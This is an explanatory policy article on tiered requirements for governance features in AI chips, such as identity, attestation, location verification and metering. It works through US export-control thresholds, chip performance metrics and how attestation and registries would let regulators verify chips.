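# Graduated governance-feature requirements for AI chips

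## What a graduated requirement is

A graduated requirement is a rule that more powerful AI chips must have more governance features. A governance feature is a function in the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) or its other software that lets an outside party verify or limit how someone uses the chip. A mid-range chip might need only features that verify its identity and firmware. A top chip would also need features that verify its location and how much computing it has done, and might be able to exchange data at full speed only with approved neighbouring chips. The simpler alternative is a single performance threshold, with the full set of features required above it and none below.

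### AI chips and clusters

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the many multiplications and additions that a neural network requires. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first used for video games. Developers use fleets of AI chips for research, training (the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers) and running the finished model. The usual standard of comparison is the H100, a data-centre GPU from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) expresses the size of fleets in H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed with an H100's.

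No single chip could train a leading model in a useful time. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, made developers report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so one chip would take some 3,000 years to perform that many. A hundred thousand of them would take twelve days at the same ideal rate, and longer in practice. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give more than 100,000 H100s as typical of frontier training. Smaller efforts still need thousands. The French company Mistral AI trained its Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200s, a later chip in the same family as the H100, according to its *Mistral 3*.

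The chips in such a cluster split the work and must keep exchanging intermediate results, so the links between them matter almost as much as the chips. Clusters are also growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026, a doubling every seven months.

### Why governments might want features in chips

A chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset and send it abroad in minutes. Few companies can make a good chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that TSMC in Taiwan dominates fabrication, Nvidia dominates design, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies critical manufacturing equipment. They also cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them can leave nearly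 all other electronics unaffected.

Governments already use this leverage at the point of sale, chiefly through US export controls, but they have much less of it afterward. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls themselves give officials no way to verify who is using a chip, detect its diversion through a third country, or stop a barred buyer from pooling weaker chips. This leaves room for smuggling. Aarne and Petrie (2025) judge in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the October 2023 revision of the US thresholds covered the relevant chips, and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal circumvention.

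A feature inside the chip could close part of that gap, and some owners might welcome it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a cheap proof of location would let an honest buyer show that it still has the chips, and might let makers keep selling to countries that would otherwise face new controls. They also warn that a badly designed feature could expose trade secrets or widen state surveillance, and that any feature would have to resist tampering by owners with money, skill and unlimited physical access.

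### The features

Five features recur in the proposals.

*Device identity* is a secret key unique to one chip, together with a certificate from the maker, that lets others recognise the chip. It makes a register of chips useful, because an inspector can match a chip in the rack to its entry.

In *attestation*, the chip signs a statement of its identity and the firmware it runs, which a remote party can check. The H100 already has the features needed for this. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at manufacture, and the chip verifies its firmware's signature at startup.

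*Location verification* means checking where a chip is, usually by timing its replies to servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server.

*Usage metering* is a tamper-resistant record of how much computation a chip has done, or of what kind.

An *interconnect restriction* limits how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips, or which chips it can connect to. One proposal that Ansari discusses would let chips in a pre-authorised group communicate at full speed, but keep traffic with any chip outside the group below one gigabyte a second.

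These features are at very different stages of development. Ansari rates twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale that runs from deployable now to speculative. Chip registers and software-based location checks rank as near-term, which means they need engineering but no fundamental research. Attestation built on security functions already on sale is also near-term, although a version that could resist a hostile state still needs research and development. On-chip metering needs research and development in any form, and networking limits built into the chip itself are speculative. The features most often proposed for the strongest chips include those furthest from being ready, so the upper tier of a graduated rule might have to start years after the lower one.

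### One cutoff or several

A single cutoff works poorly for a chip like the H200, which is a strong data-centre chip but no longer near the top of the market. If regulators set the cutoff low enough to include it, they also cover many weaker chips, which must then carry metering and networking limits meant mainly to govern the largest training runs. A university with a few dozen modest accelerators pays for features that provide little useful information. If regulators set the cutoff above the H200, that burden disappears, but the chip then lacks even the verifiable identity that would help an inspector trace a smuggled unit, although Mistral AI needed only 3,000 H200s to train a large model.

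A graduated requirement is meant to avoid this choice by giving different features different thresholds. Let *v*(*p*) be the value of having some feature on a chip of performance *p*, and let *c* be the feature's cost per chip. If value rises with performance, the best threshold for that feature is the *p* at which *v*(*p*) = *c*. This threshold is low for a cheap feature that is useful on any chip worth smuggling, such as identity, and high for an expensive feature that matters mainly in very large clusters. A single cutoff works nearly as well as graduated ones, and is much easier to administer, when the features' best thresholds are close together, but when they are far apart it will be badly placed for at least one feature.

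Existing arguments support different thresholds. O'Gara and colleagues want hardware mechanisms to target frontier development, which favours a high threshold. They argue that overseeing a handful of very large developers is more feasible and more desirable than overseeing the many start-ups and academics who also use AI chips. For data-centre chips made before any feature requirement existed, Aarne and Petrie think the threshold for registration alone could be comparatively low, since a register costs little to run and would make it easier to extend oversight later. Neither paper proposes a graduated requirement for features, but together they come close to its logic, which is to apply light duties from a low threshold and add heavy ones only near the top.

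The algebra's weakness is that it values chips one at a time. Training capacity depends on the whole cluster, and enough weak chips can match the total of fewer strong ones. US export law now accounts for this in one place. A November 2026 rule, summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is triggered by the combined performance that a data centre makes available to companies based in China and certain other countries. A graduated requirement based only on the single chip doesn't cover this total, so it needs another measure, such as an interconnect restriction, to deal with large numbers of chips from the tier below.

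Adding tiers also adds tier boundaries, the values of a performance measure at which the required set of features changes. Economists call such a boundary a notch, because a small change in the product causes a jump in its regulatory cost. A designer whose chip lands just over a boundary has a reason to reduce its performance. A scheme with three tiers has two boundaries, compared with one for a single cutoff, and the regulator must define, test and update the requirements on each side of both.

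### A hypothetical scheme with three bands

The following sections use one running hypothetical example, which no government has proposed. It sorts chips by total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's speed. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

| TPP of the chip | Governance features it must carry |
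|---|---|
| Below 4,800 | None |
| 4,800 up to 21,000 | Device identity and attestation |
| 21,000 or more | Device identity, attestation, location verification, usage metering and an interconnect restriction |

Both numbers come from rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, but they serve a different purpose there. The 4,800 figure is one of the thresholds that bring a chip under export entry 3A090, the main US control on AI chips, whose text appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A seller needs a licence or a licence exception to ship a chip at or above that threshold to the destinations the entry covers. The threshold limits who may receive the chip but does not require any feature to be built into it.

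The newer and narrower figure of 21,000 comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which changed how officials treat applications to export chips from the United States to China and Macau. Officials now consider an application case by case if the chip is below both 21,000 and a separate limit on memory bandwidth, and the exporter meets a list of conditions. They start from a presumption of refusal if the chip is at or above either limit. The agency names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that fall under the limits, and describes the rule as covering the H200 "and its equivalents, as well as less advanced chips".

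So 21,000 reflects a decision about which existing products China might buy. Nobody derived it or 4,800 by working out the performance at which a usage meter becomes worth its cost. The numbers are convenient because the industry already calculates TPP for its products and existing chips fall on both sides of each threshold. In the running example, the H200 falls in the middle band. It would have to identify itself and attest to its firmware, but it would have no built-in limit on how many H200s its owner could link.

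The scheme would apply only to new chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on the governance of openly released models, notes that existing data-centre chips, some of which have no capacity for attestation, will stay in service through a long transition even if every new generation carries governance features. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need eighteen months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that the resulting chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. For most of a decade, then, a buyer who wanted to avoid the upper tier could look for older hardware.

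### Where the idea stands

No law in force appears to set graduated feature requirements for chips based on their performance. The closest current proposal in the United States, the Chip Security Act, concerns tracking exported chips and would accept facility inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

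Among researchers, Aarne and Petrie come closest to asking the question directly. They discuss the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a proposed extra processor sealed in with the AI chip that could let others verify claims about what the chip has done and could enforce rules on what it may do. They list questions that an international body running such a system would need to settle, including what counts as an AI-relevant chip, which chips must have the extra processor, whether to make exceptions for products such as gaming GPUs, and what to do about clusters of chips that lack it. They decline to answer these questions because, they say, the answers depend on the policy's goals, the technology of the day and the risks that people then see in different uses of computing power.

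They do think workable answers exist. Their main evidence is the US export threshold, which they call an imperfect but useful proof of concept. They would probably exempt consumer GPUs. They expect that training very powerful models across large numbers of home computers will probably never be feasible, which would let regulators concentrate on data centres. They also expect countries to renegotiate any threshold continually as chips and models change.

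The main option they set out for sorting chips by performance is still a single cutoff, with flexHEG capabilities on every chip above some level. But their design also allows another kind of graduation. If the same guarantee processor can enforce different rules, a regulator could require identical hardware on every chip above the lower boundary and vary only the rules. The tiers would then differ in software, which a maker can change after sale, but mid-range chips would have to include the full hardware even though they might never need it.

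## How a chip is assigned to a tier

A formula is meant to determine a chip's tier from its specifications. The running example uses only TPP. Actual export rules also consider silicon area, memory speed and how the seller advertises the chip, because any single measure misclassifies some chips.

### Total processing performance

AI chips spend much of their working time on multiply-accumulate operations, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The Bureau of Industry and Security builds its definition of TPP in export entry 3A090 on the peak rate of these operations:

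TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. The 2 follows the industry's habit of counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so multiplying the speed advertised on a datasheet by the bit length gives the TPP. For a chip with several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

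Nvidia rates the H200 at 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. The table applies the same formula to four other chips, using their makers' ratings. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and the B200 and B300 belong to its Blackwell generation. Some newer rules also use memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, which is not part of TPP.

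| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | TPP (approx.) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Features in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,370 | 4,000 | None |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Identity, attestation |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 16 | 20,900 | 6,000 | Identity, attestation |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 | 8,000 | All five |
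| Nvidia B300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 8,000 | All five |

The MI325X's TPP is less than half a percent below the upper boundary of 21,000. If its clock speed were slightly higher, AMD would have to add location verification, usage metering and an interconnect restriction. The B300 has nearly three times the MI325X's TPP, but is subject to the same requirements as a chip that just reaches 21,000.

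### Number formats, sparsity and multiple dies

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by bit length to correct for the fact that chips usually work faster on shorter numbers. The H200 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is the same in either format. The correction fails when a designer favours one format. The B300 has a TPP of about 40,000 at 16 bits but 60,000 at 4 bits, and the export rule uses the highest value. A chip with the same ratio between the two and a 16-bit TPP of 15,000 would score 22,500 at 4 bits, which would put it in the top band. That band's features are aimed at large training runs, but developers use 4-bit arithmetic mainly to run finished models.

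The first version of the export entry, from 2022, multiplied bit length by trillions of operations per second but did not define "operation". Commenters objected that the industry had no consistent definition either. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed and replaced the measure with TPP in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

Counting sparsity could produce an even larger error. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros in a model follow a fixed pattern, and makers often advertise the higher speed that results. With sparsity, Nvidia's figure for the H200 doubles to about 1,979 trillion operations per second, which would give a TPP of about 31,700 and put the chip in the top band. The export rule counts only dense arithmetic, in which the chip performs every multiplication. A graduated requirement that used the 21,000 threshold without the dense-only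 rule would cover the H200, which BIS deliberately placed below that threshold.

Modern packages can also hold several dies, the separate pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. The B200 has two, and its TPP of 36,000 counts both. If Nvidia sold each die as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of about 18,000 and fall in the middle band. A buyer of two would still have the same arithmetic capacity as one B200, but with a slower link between the dies.

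### Performance density and the export bands

BIS added performance density in October 2023 because it was concerned that a buyer could replace restricted chips with a larger number of smaller data-centre chips that had the same combined computing power. Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres. Cutting a chip in half halves both its TPP and its die area, so its performance density stays the same.

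The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type used in advanced manufacturing. A designer therefore can't lower the density by attaching a large piece of cheap silicon made with an older process. Adding area made with the advanced process does lower the density, but it is expensive.

Entry 3A090 combines the two measures into two classes of processor.

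| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 up to 5.92 |

A chip belongs to a class if it fits either of that class's rows. The H200's main die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. If the only limit were a TPP of 4,800, a designer could avoid it by dividing the H200's capacity among four chips with a TPP of just under 4,000 each. The density rule still covers those chips, and it would cover nine chips of about 1,760 each, but not ten of about 1,580, which fall below its TPP floor of 1,600. The floor exempts chips such as phone processors, which can be very dense but far too slow to matter for training.

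The running example has no density measure, so four quarter-size H200s would carry no governance features. A density clause for the middle band would close most of that gap.

BIS described the 2023 structure as a "tiered approach". Class .a covered the most powerful data-centre chips, which needed a licence for the destinations of concern. Class .b covered weaker chips that a well-resourced developer could still use to train large systems. Sellers could ship these without a licence, but had to notify BIS before sending them to China or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials then had 25 days to review the sale. The duties already rose with performance, but they applied to the sale rather than the chip's design.

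The H20 falls outside both classes, which shows how narrow the gaps between the bands are. Its die is the same size as the H200's. Its TPP is about 30 points too low for the first row of class .b, and its density of about 2.9 is 0.3 too low for the second.

These thresholds appear to be unchanged. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, and its summary lists new licence requirements for certain data centres and countries and stricter duties for chip manufacturers, but no new TPP or density limits.

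### Chips not meant for data centres

Entry 3A090 leaves out chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". BIS said it wanted to keep the density rules from covering more and more consumer products as chips improved. A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or above belongs to class .a, but its seller can use the lighter notification procedure.

Two Nvidia products built on the same die design show how much depends on this test. The L4, a data-centre card, has a TPP of about 1,900 and a density of about 6.6, which puts it in class .a. The RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, is faster, with a TPP of about 2,600, but the entry does not cover it. The test depends on what the maker intended and advertised, which does not stop a buyer from installing the gaming card in a server, though the card's licence terms, cooling and memory might make that inconvenient.

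Performance alone would bring many consumer products into the middle band, so a graduated requirement needs some way to deal with them. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, so the running example would require it to have a device identity and attestation. Copying the export rule's exclusion would not exempt the card, because that exclusion stops at a TPP of 4,800. Aarne and Petrie favour exempting all consumer GPUs, which would remove the burden but leave the strongest gaming cards without governance features.

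BIS took a stricter approach to finished equipment. When a commenter asked it to exclude computers that contain only one controlled chip, it refused because sellers could then evade the rule by building chips into larger products. A feature requirement could likewise apply to a chip whatever product it is built into.

### Exceeding one limit or all of them

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first controls on advanced AI chips. Entry 3A090 originally covered a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at a total of 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition had a sensible aim, since large training runs depend on fast links. But a chip of any speed could avoid the controls if its links were slow enough, and Nvidia soon sold versions of its chips with slower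 links.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the interconnect condition, citing public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of the rule's effect on national security. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the changes as a response to workarounds. BIS had also learned that some uncontrolled chips could train models nearly as well as controlled ones. In its reply to one commenter, BIS wrote that it was keeping the transfer-rate parameter, but the entry's new text does not include it.

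A rule that covers only chips exceeding every limit costs a designer much less to avoid than one that covers chips exceeding any limit. Let *c*ᵢ be the cost of bringing specification *i* below its limit. Under the first rule, the designer needs to bring only one specification below its limit, so the cost is the smallest *c*ᵢ. Under the second, the designer must lower every specification that is too high, and the cost is roughly the sum of their *c*ᵢ. In 2022 the least costly change was to slow the chip's links, which did not reduce its arithmetic speed.

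Rules with alternative limits have the opposite fault, because they can cover chips that are extreme in one respect and harmless in others. According to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*, the 2022 package had a companion entry for less powerful chips that covered any chip that performed at least 8 trillion operations a second or exchanged at least 150 gigabytes a second with other chips. A network switch chip can move thousands of gigabytes a second while doing little arithmetic. Distinguishing such products from the chips the rule is meant to cover takes an extra exclusion or a judgment about what the product is for. BIS has said that it did not mean the 2022 controls to cover telecommunications equipment.

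The better choice depends on what the tier requires. Alternative limits suit the middle band of the running example, because giving a few harmless chips a device identity is a small burden. In the top band, wrongly including or excluding a chip has serious consequences. A reasonable compromise there is to follow the density rule, which uses alternative limits but doesn't apply the second one below a minimum TPP.

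### Memory bandwidth

TPP is least informative about a chip's ability to run large language models. To generate each new piece of text, a chip has to read most or all of a conventional model's weights (the numbers set during training) from memory. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can read the whole model at most 57 times a second, compared with at most 69 for an H200. For a single user, the H20 could therefore produce text at more than 80% of the H200's speed, with only 15% of its TPP. The H200's advantage grows when the chips serve many users at once, because each reading of the weights then supports much more arithmetic.

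The running example places the H20 in the bottom band, where chips need no governance features. This is defensible if regulators are concerned only with training, but it is a serious mistake if they also want to know who can run large numbers of AI agents.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review only for chips with total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X is below both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000. A chip with modest TPP but 8,000 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth would not qualify.

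The memory bandwidth figure covers memory both inside and outside the chip's package. If a chip reaches some of its memory over its links to other chips, the exporter may count that traffic as either memory or interconnect bandwidth, but must count it. Otherwise a designer could exclude bandwidth from the calculation by moving memory to another part of the machine. The rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, although exporters must report it.

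### Windows around particular products

On 14 January 2026, the day before that rule took effect, President Trump announced a 25% tariff that uses the same two measures in a very different way. The law firm Pillsbury describes two windows, and a chip owes the tariff only if both its figures fall inside one of them:

- TPP above 14,000 and below 17,500, with memory bandwidth above 4,500 and below 5,000 gigabytes a second; or
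- TPP above 20,800 and below 21,100, with memory bandwidth above 5,800 and below 6,200 gigabytes a second.

The H200 falls in the first window and the MI325X in the second, and the White House named both as examples. The tariff does not apply to a chip with a TPP of 18,000 or to a B300. Pillsbury notes that the tariff exempts nearly all domestic uses, so in practice it seems to apply to chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

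A performance window, with a lower and an upper limit, can identify a product precisely without naming it. Windows would be a poor basis for a graduated requirement, because a designer could avoid some duties by making a chip faster. Such a requirement has to use thresholds with no upper limit, so that extra performance never reduces the list of required features.

### The proposed AI Overwatch Act

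The AI Overwatch Act, a bill to restrict chip exports to China and other countries of concern, has two classes of chip. In June, its House sponsor, Brian Mast, offered a version (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) that would require licences and congressional review for exports of "covered" chips and ban exports of "restricted" chips to those countries.

A chip would be covered if it met any of the following tests, among others:

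- a TPP of 4,800 or more;
- a TPP of 2,400 or more with a density of 1.6 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 or more; or
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second, interconnect bandwidth of 1,100, or a sum of the two of 1,700.

The H20 does not meet the first three tests, but its memory bandwidth is almost three times the threshold in the fourth. It would therefore be covered, although the current export entry does not cover it. Unlike the density rule, the fourth test has no minimum TPP. It would also restore interconnect speed as a criterion, but as an alternative ground for control, so slowing a fast chip's links would no longer exempt it.

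A covered chip would be restricted if its TPP was at least 21,000, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density was at least 21. The H200, with a density of about 19, falls just below both limits. Blackwell chips exceed the TPP limit, and the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) uses them as its example of the restricted class.

The date a chip first went on sale would also matter. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the first three tests for a covered chip would be enough to make it restricted. A new chip with exactly the H200's specifications would face the ban even though the H200 itself would not. This would prevent companies from designing new chips to fall just under 21,000, but performance alone would no longer determine a chip's class. A graduated feature requirement could use a similar date rule to spare existing designs while applying a lower boundary to new ones.

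Mast's text excludes every chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, regardless of TPP. The current export control entry excludes such chips only if their TPP is below 4,800. If Congress adopted the broader exclusion, chipmakers would have more incentive to present powerful chips as gaming or workstation products.

The thresholds would also be hard to revise. Officials could not change them until two years after the Commerce Department submitted a required AI strategy to Congress, and any change would need a majority vote of an interagency committee. Over two years, a threshold that at first covers only the top chips could come to cover most new data-centre chips.

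The final thresholds could still differ. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill and were expected to release the bill's text within days. It describes a ban of at least eighteen months on Blackwell-class chips. The ban in Mast's June text has no stated end date, so negotiators may have changed other provisions too.

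### Who checks the numbers

All these calculations start from figures that the chip's maker supplies. Under entry 3A090, a chip's speed is the highest theoretically possible, which is assumed to be the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its literature. The two can differ when firmware limits the speed. For example, if a chip could reach a TPP of 25,000 but its firmware limits it to 20,000 and the maker advertises 20,000, the chip would fall in the middle band of the running example instead of the top band, where its theoretical maximum would place it.

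Under the January 2026 rule, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment before export. The laboratory confirms TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory in the package. The exporter must also explain any changes to the chip model's specifications since its launch. Testing can reveal that a chip is faster than advertised, but a speed test alone can't show what a later firmware update would unlock. A graduated requirement should therefore count the unlocked speed unless the maker has permanently disabled the extra capacity in hardware.

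A dishonest designer might also understate a chip's performance to the factory that makes it. Since 2025, BIS has required manufacturers and packaging companies to presume that advanced logic chips belong to class .a and are meant for data centres. They can rebut this presumption with a datasheet from a designer that BIS accepts, or in some cases by showing that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The factory can estimate the transistor count itself by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. The estimate may be far too high, but a chip with an estimate below 30 billion is certainly under the limit.

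The 2025 text raises the transistor allowance for chips without high-bandwidth memory (the fast, stacked memory that most leading AI chips use) to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The TPP and density limits have no such schedule. In November 2026 BIS made the presumption harder to rebut, and Morrison Foerster note that the change affects chips from designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. A graduated requirement could use the same method. The factory would treat an unfamiliar advanced chip as top-tier until someone it has reason to trust shows otherwise.

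## The lower tier: device identity and attestation

The running example requires two features in its middle band, device identity and attestation. Both depend on a private key, which is a secret number that the chip stores and uses to sign messages. The matching public key lets anyone check a signature but not produce one.

### How a chip proves what it is

1. The maker fixes a private key in the chip at manufacture. Nvidia's chips never expose it to software, firmware or the host computer, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.
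2. The maker certifies the matching public key, usually through a chain of certificates. For its network switches, Nvidia has a root authority that certifies an intermediate one at headquarters. That one certifies authorities at each factory, and these certify the individual devices.
3. When the chip starts, its boot code checks and measures the firmware. A measurement is a hash, a short number computed from the code that changes if anyone alters the code.
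4. A verifier, which is a program acting for whoever wants the proof, sends the chip a fresh random number called a nonce.
5. The chip signs a report that contains the nonce and the measurements.
6. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with reference values that the maker has published.

The verifier sends a nonce *n*. The chip returns the measurement *m* = *H*(firmware) and the signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *n* ‖ *m*), where *k* is the chip's private key and ‖ joins the two values. The verifier accepts the reply if *s* is valid under the certified public key, *n* is the nonce it just sent, and *m* equals the reference value. Without the nonce, an owner could record one good reply and resend it after replacing the firmware or selling the chip.

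Step 3 relies on a root of trust, a small piece of hardware or code that has to be trusted because nothing beneath it can check it. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes how each startup stage verifies and measures the next before handing over control. On Nvidia's chips, the root of trust is on the die. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that once the chip has loaded its signed firmware, hardware prevents changes to the firmware until the next reset.

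Secure boot means that a chip refuses to load unsigned firmware. It is easier to build than attestation, as Ruiloba Portilla points out, because the chip needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite. Attestation also requires the chip to keep a private key secret for as long as it is in service. A product can therefore have secure boot and still be unable to prove anything to an outsider.

A regulator that relies on this exchange also relies on the maker. Nvidia issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and runs the usual verification service. The regulator could run its own verifier, but a dishonest or compromised maker could still certify a key that isn't in any chip.

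Chips that nobody has tampered with sometimes fail attestation. Nvidia repairs some Hopper-generation GPUs, a group that includes the H100 and H200, by permanently switching off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the chip's measurements, and with certain driver versions a healthy chip then fails attestation. A failed check justifies an inquiry, but automatic penalties would punish some owners for a repair.

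### What it costs

The chip needs protected storage for the key, a root of trust, secure boot and cryptographic circuits. The best public figure for the size of these components comes from Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established in 2022. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post for Microsoft, puts the complete subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key handling.

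At roughly four transistors a gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so Caliptra would add less than 0.01%. A gate count can omit memory and wiring, but even ten times that share would be under 0.1%, so the extra silicon would cost almost nothing on a chip this size.

Engineering costs are harder to estimate, and there seems to be no public figure in money or staff time. The first version of Caliptra provided identity and measurement, and the complete subsystem followed in October 2025, three years after the project began. A designer can now adopt the published design, but still has to integrate it, load keys securely at the factory, run a certificate authority and publish reference values for every firmware release. Most of that work is the same for a thousand chips as for a million, so the burden is greatest for small designers. Any security certification would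 add more work.

Device identity and attestation slow a chip little or not at all. CHIPS Alliance, which hosts the Caliptra specification, says Caliptra works during startup and upgrades and so can't measurably slow the system. Nvidia reports a larger slowdown for confidential computing, a mode that also encrypts data while the chip is working on it. In Nvidia's tests on the B300, the mode reduced a language model's output by between 1% and 7.5%. The company attributes the loss to encryption and slower submission of work, and describes attestation as typically a single event at startup. A lower tier that required attestation without the encryption would avoid nearly all of this loss.

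### Which chips support attestation today

Much of Nvidia's data-centre range already supports attestation. Release notes from Nvidia (2025) list confidential computing, which includes attestation, for the H100, H200, H20, H800 and B200, and for a workstation-class card, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. Nvidia has since added the B300. Intel also lists the H100 and B200 as supported by its own attestation service.

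| Chip | Band in the running example | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Bottom | Supported |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | Middle | Supported |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming) | Middle | Not on Nvidia's lists |
| AMD MI325X | Middle | Unclear |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | Top | Supported |

AMD has committed to Caliptra for its server silicon, but that doesn't establish whether the MI325X can attest. Nvidia's lists include neither its gaming cards nor its small desktop AI computer, the DGX Spark, even though the Spark has a Blackwell GPU. A reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* confirms that the Spark lacks confidential computing.

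The lower boundary of 4,800 doesn't match the hardware very well. The H20 can attest but falls in the band where the rule requires nothing, while the RTX 4090 falls in the middle band and would probably need new hardware. Attestation support currently divides data-centre products from consumer ones, and a regulator who wanted quick compliance would start with that division.

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs both support attestation, and the process for a single GPU is identical on both, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia supports attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. Nvidia's announcement of Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, states that limit for the service, but it does not apply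 to the chips in general.

The difference seems to depend on whether the machine is running in confidential-computing mode. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide for the fleet tool limits the tool's attestation to Blackwell and newer chips on systems outside that mode. Hopper owners can use the tool without attestation. An H200 therefore has the key and can sign a report, but apparently only in confidential-computing mode.

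That would seriously restrict anyone training a large model. In the August 2025 release, the mode's single-GPU version on Hopper gave each virtual machine one GPU, and the multi-GPU version worked only within one type of eight-GPU server. Neither supported GPUDirect RDMA, which lets GPUs in different servers exchange data without passing it through the host's memory. The owner of 3,000 H200s could presumably restart servers in this mode for an occasional check. That would prove which chips they were, but would reveal little about the firmware they ran between checks. The owner would need new software from Nvidia for continuous checks, and Hopper's hardware may not allow them.

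### What a regulator learns from this tier alone

Attestation becomes much more useful with a registry of chips, whose entries might hold each chip's identifier, model, first buyer and declared site.

A counterfeit with no certified key fails attestation immediately. If somebody has copied a genuine chip's key, the registry may receive two live replies under one identity, which shows that at least one is false. Police who seize a chip with its label removed can power it up, read its identity and find the first buyer. Some chips stay below a tier boundary because their firmware limits their speed, and attestation measurements show whether a chip still runs that firmware.

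Attestation can establish the minimum number of chips an owner has access to, but not the total. If an owner declares 3,000 chips and the verifier receives 3,000 valid replies with different identities, the owner has access to at least that many, but it may have others that it never connects. The replies also do not show that the chips are in the declared building, since the owner can forward each challenge over the internet to a chip somewhere else.

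Physical inspection can close part of this gap. Ruiloba Portilla describes schemes that would follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using inspections, cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. Suppose an owner has secretly moved 5% of a large fleet abroad but still forwards challenges to the missing chips, so every remote check succeeds. An inspector picks registered chips at random and challenges each one on site, with the server cut off from outside networks. The chance of missing the diversion after *n* chips is about 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 59. An inspector can check 59 chips in one visit, though nobody could track millions by hand.

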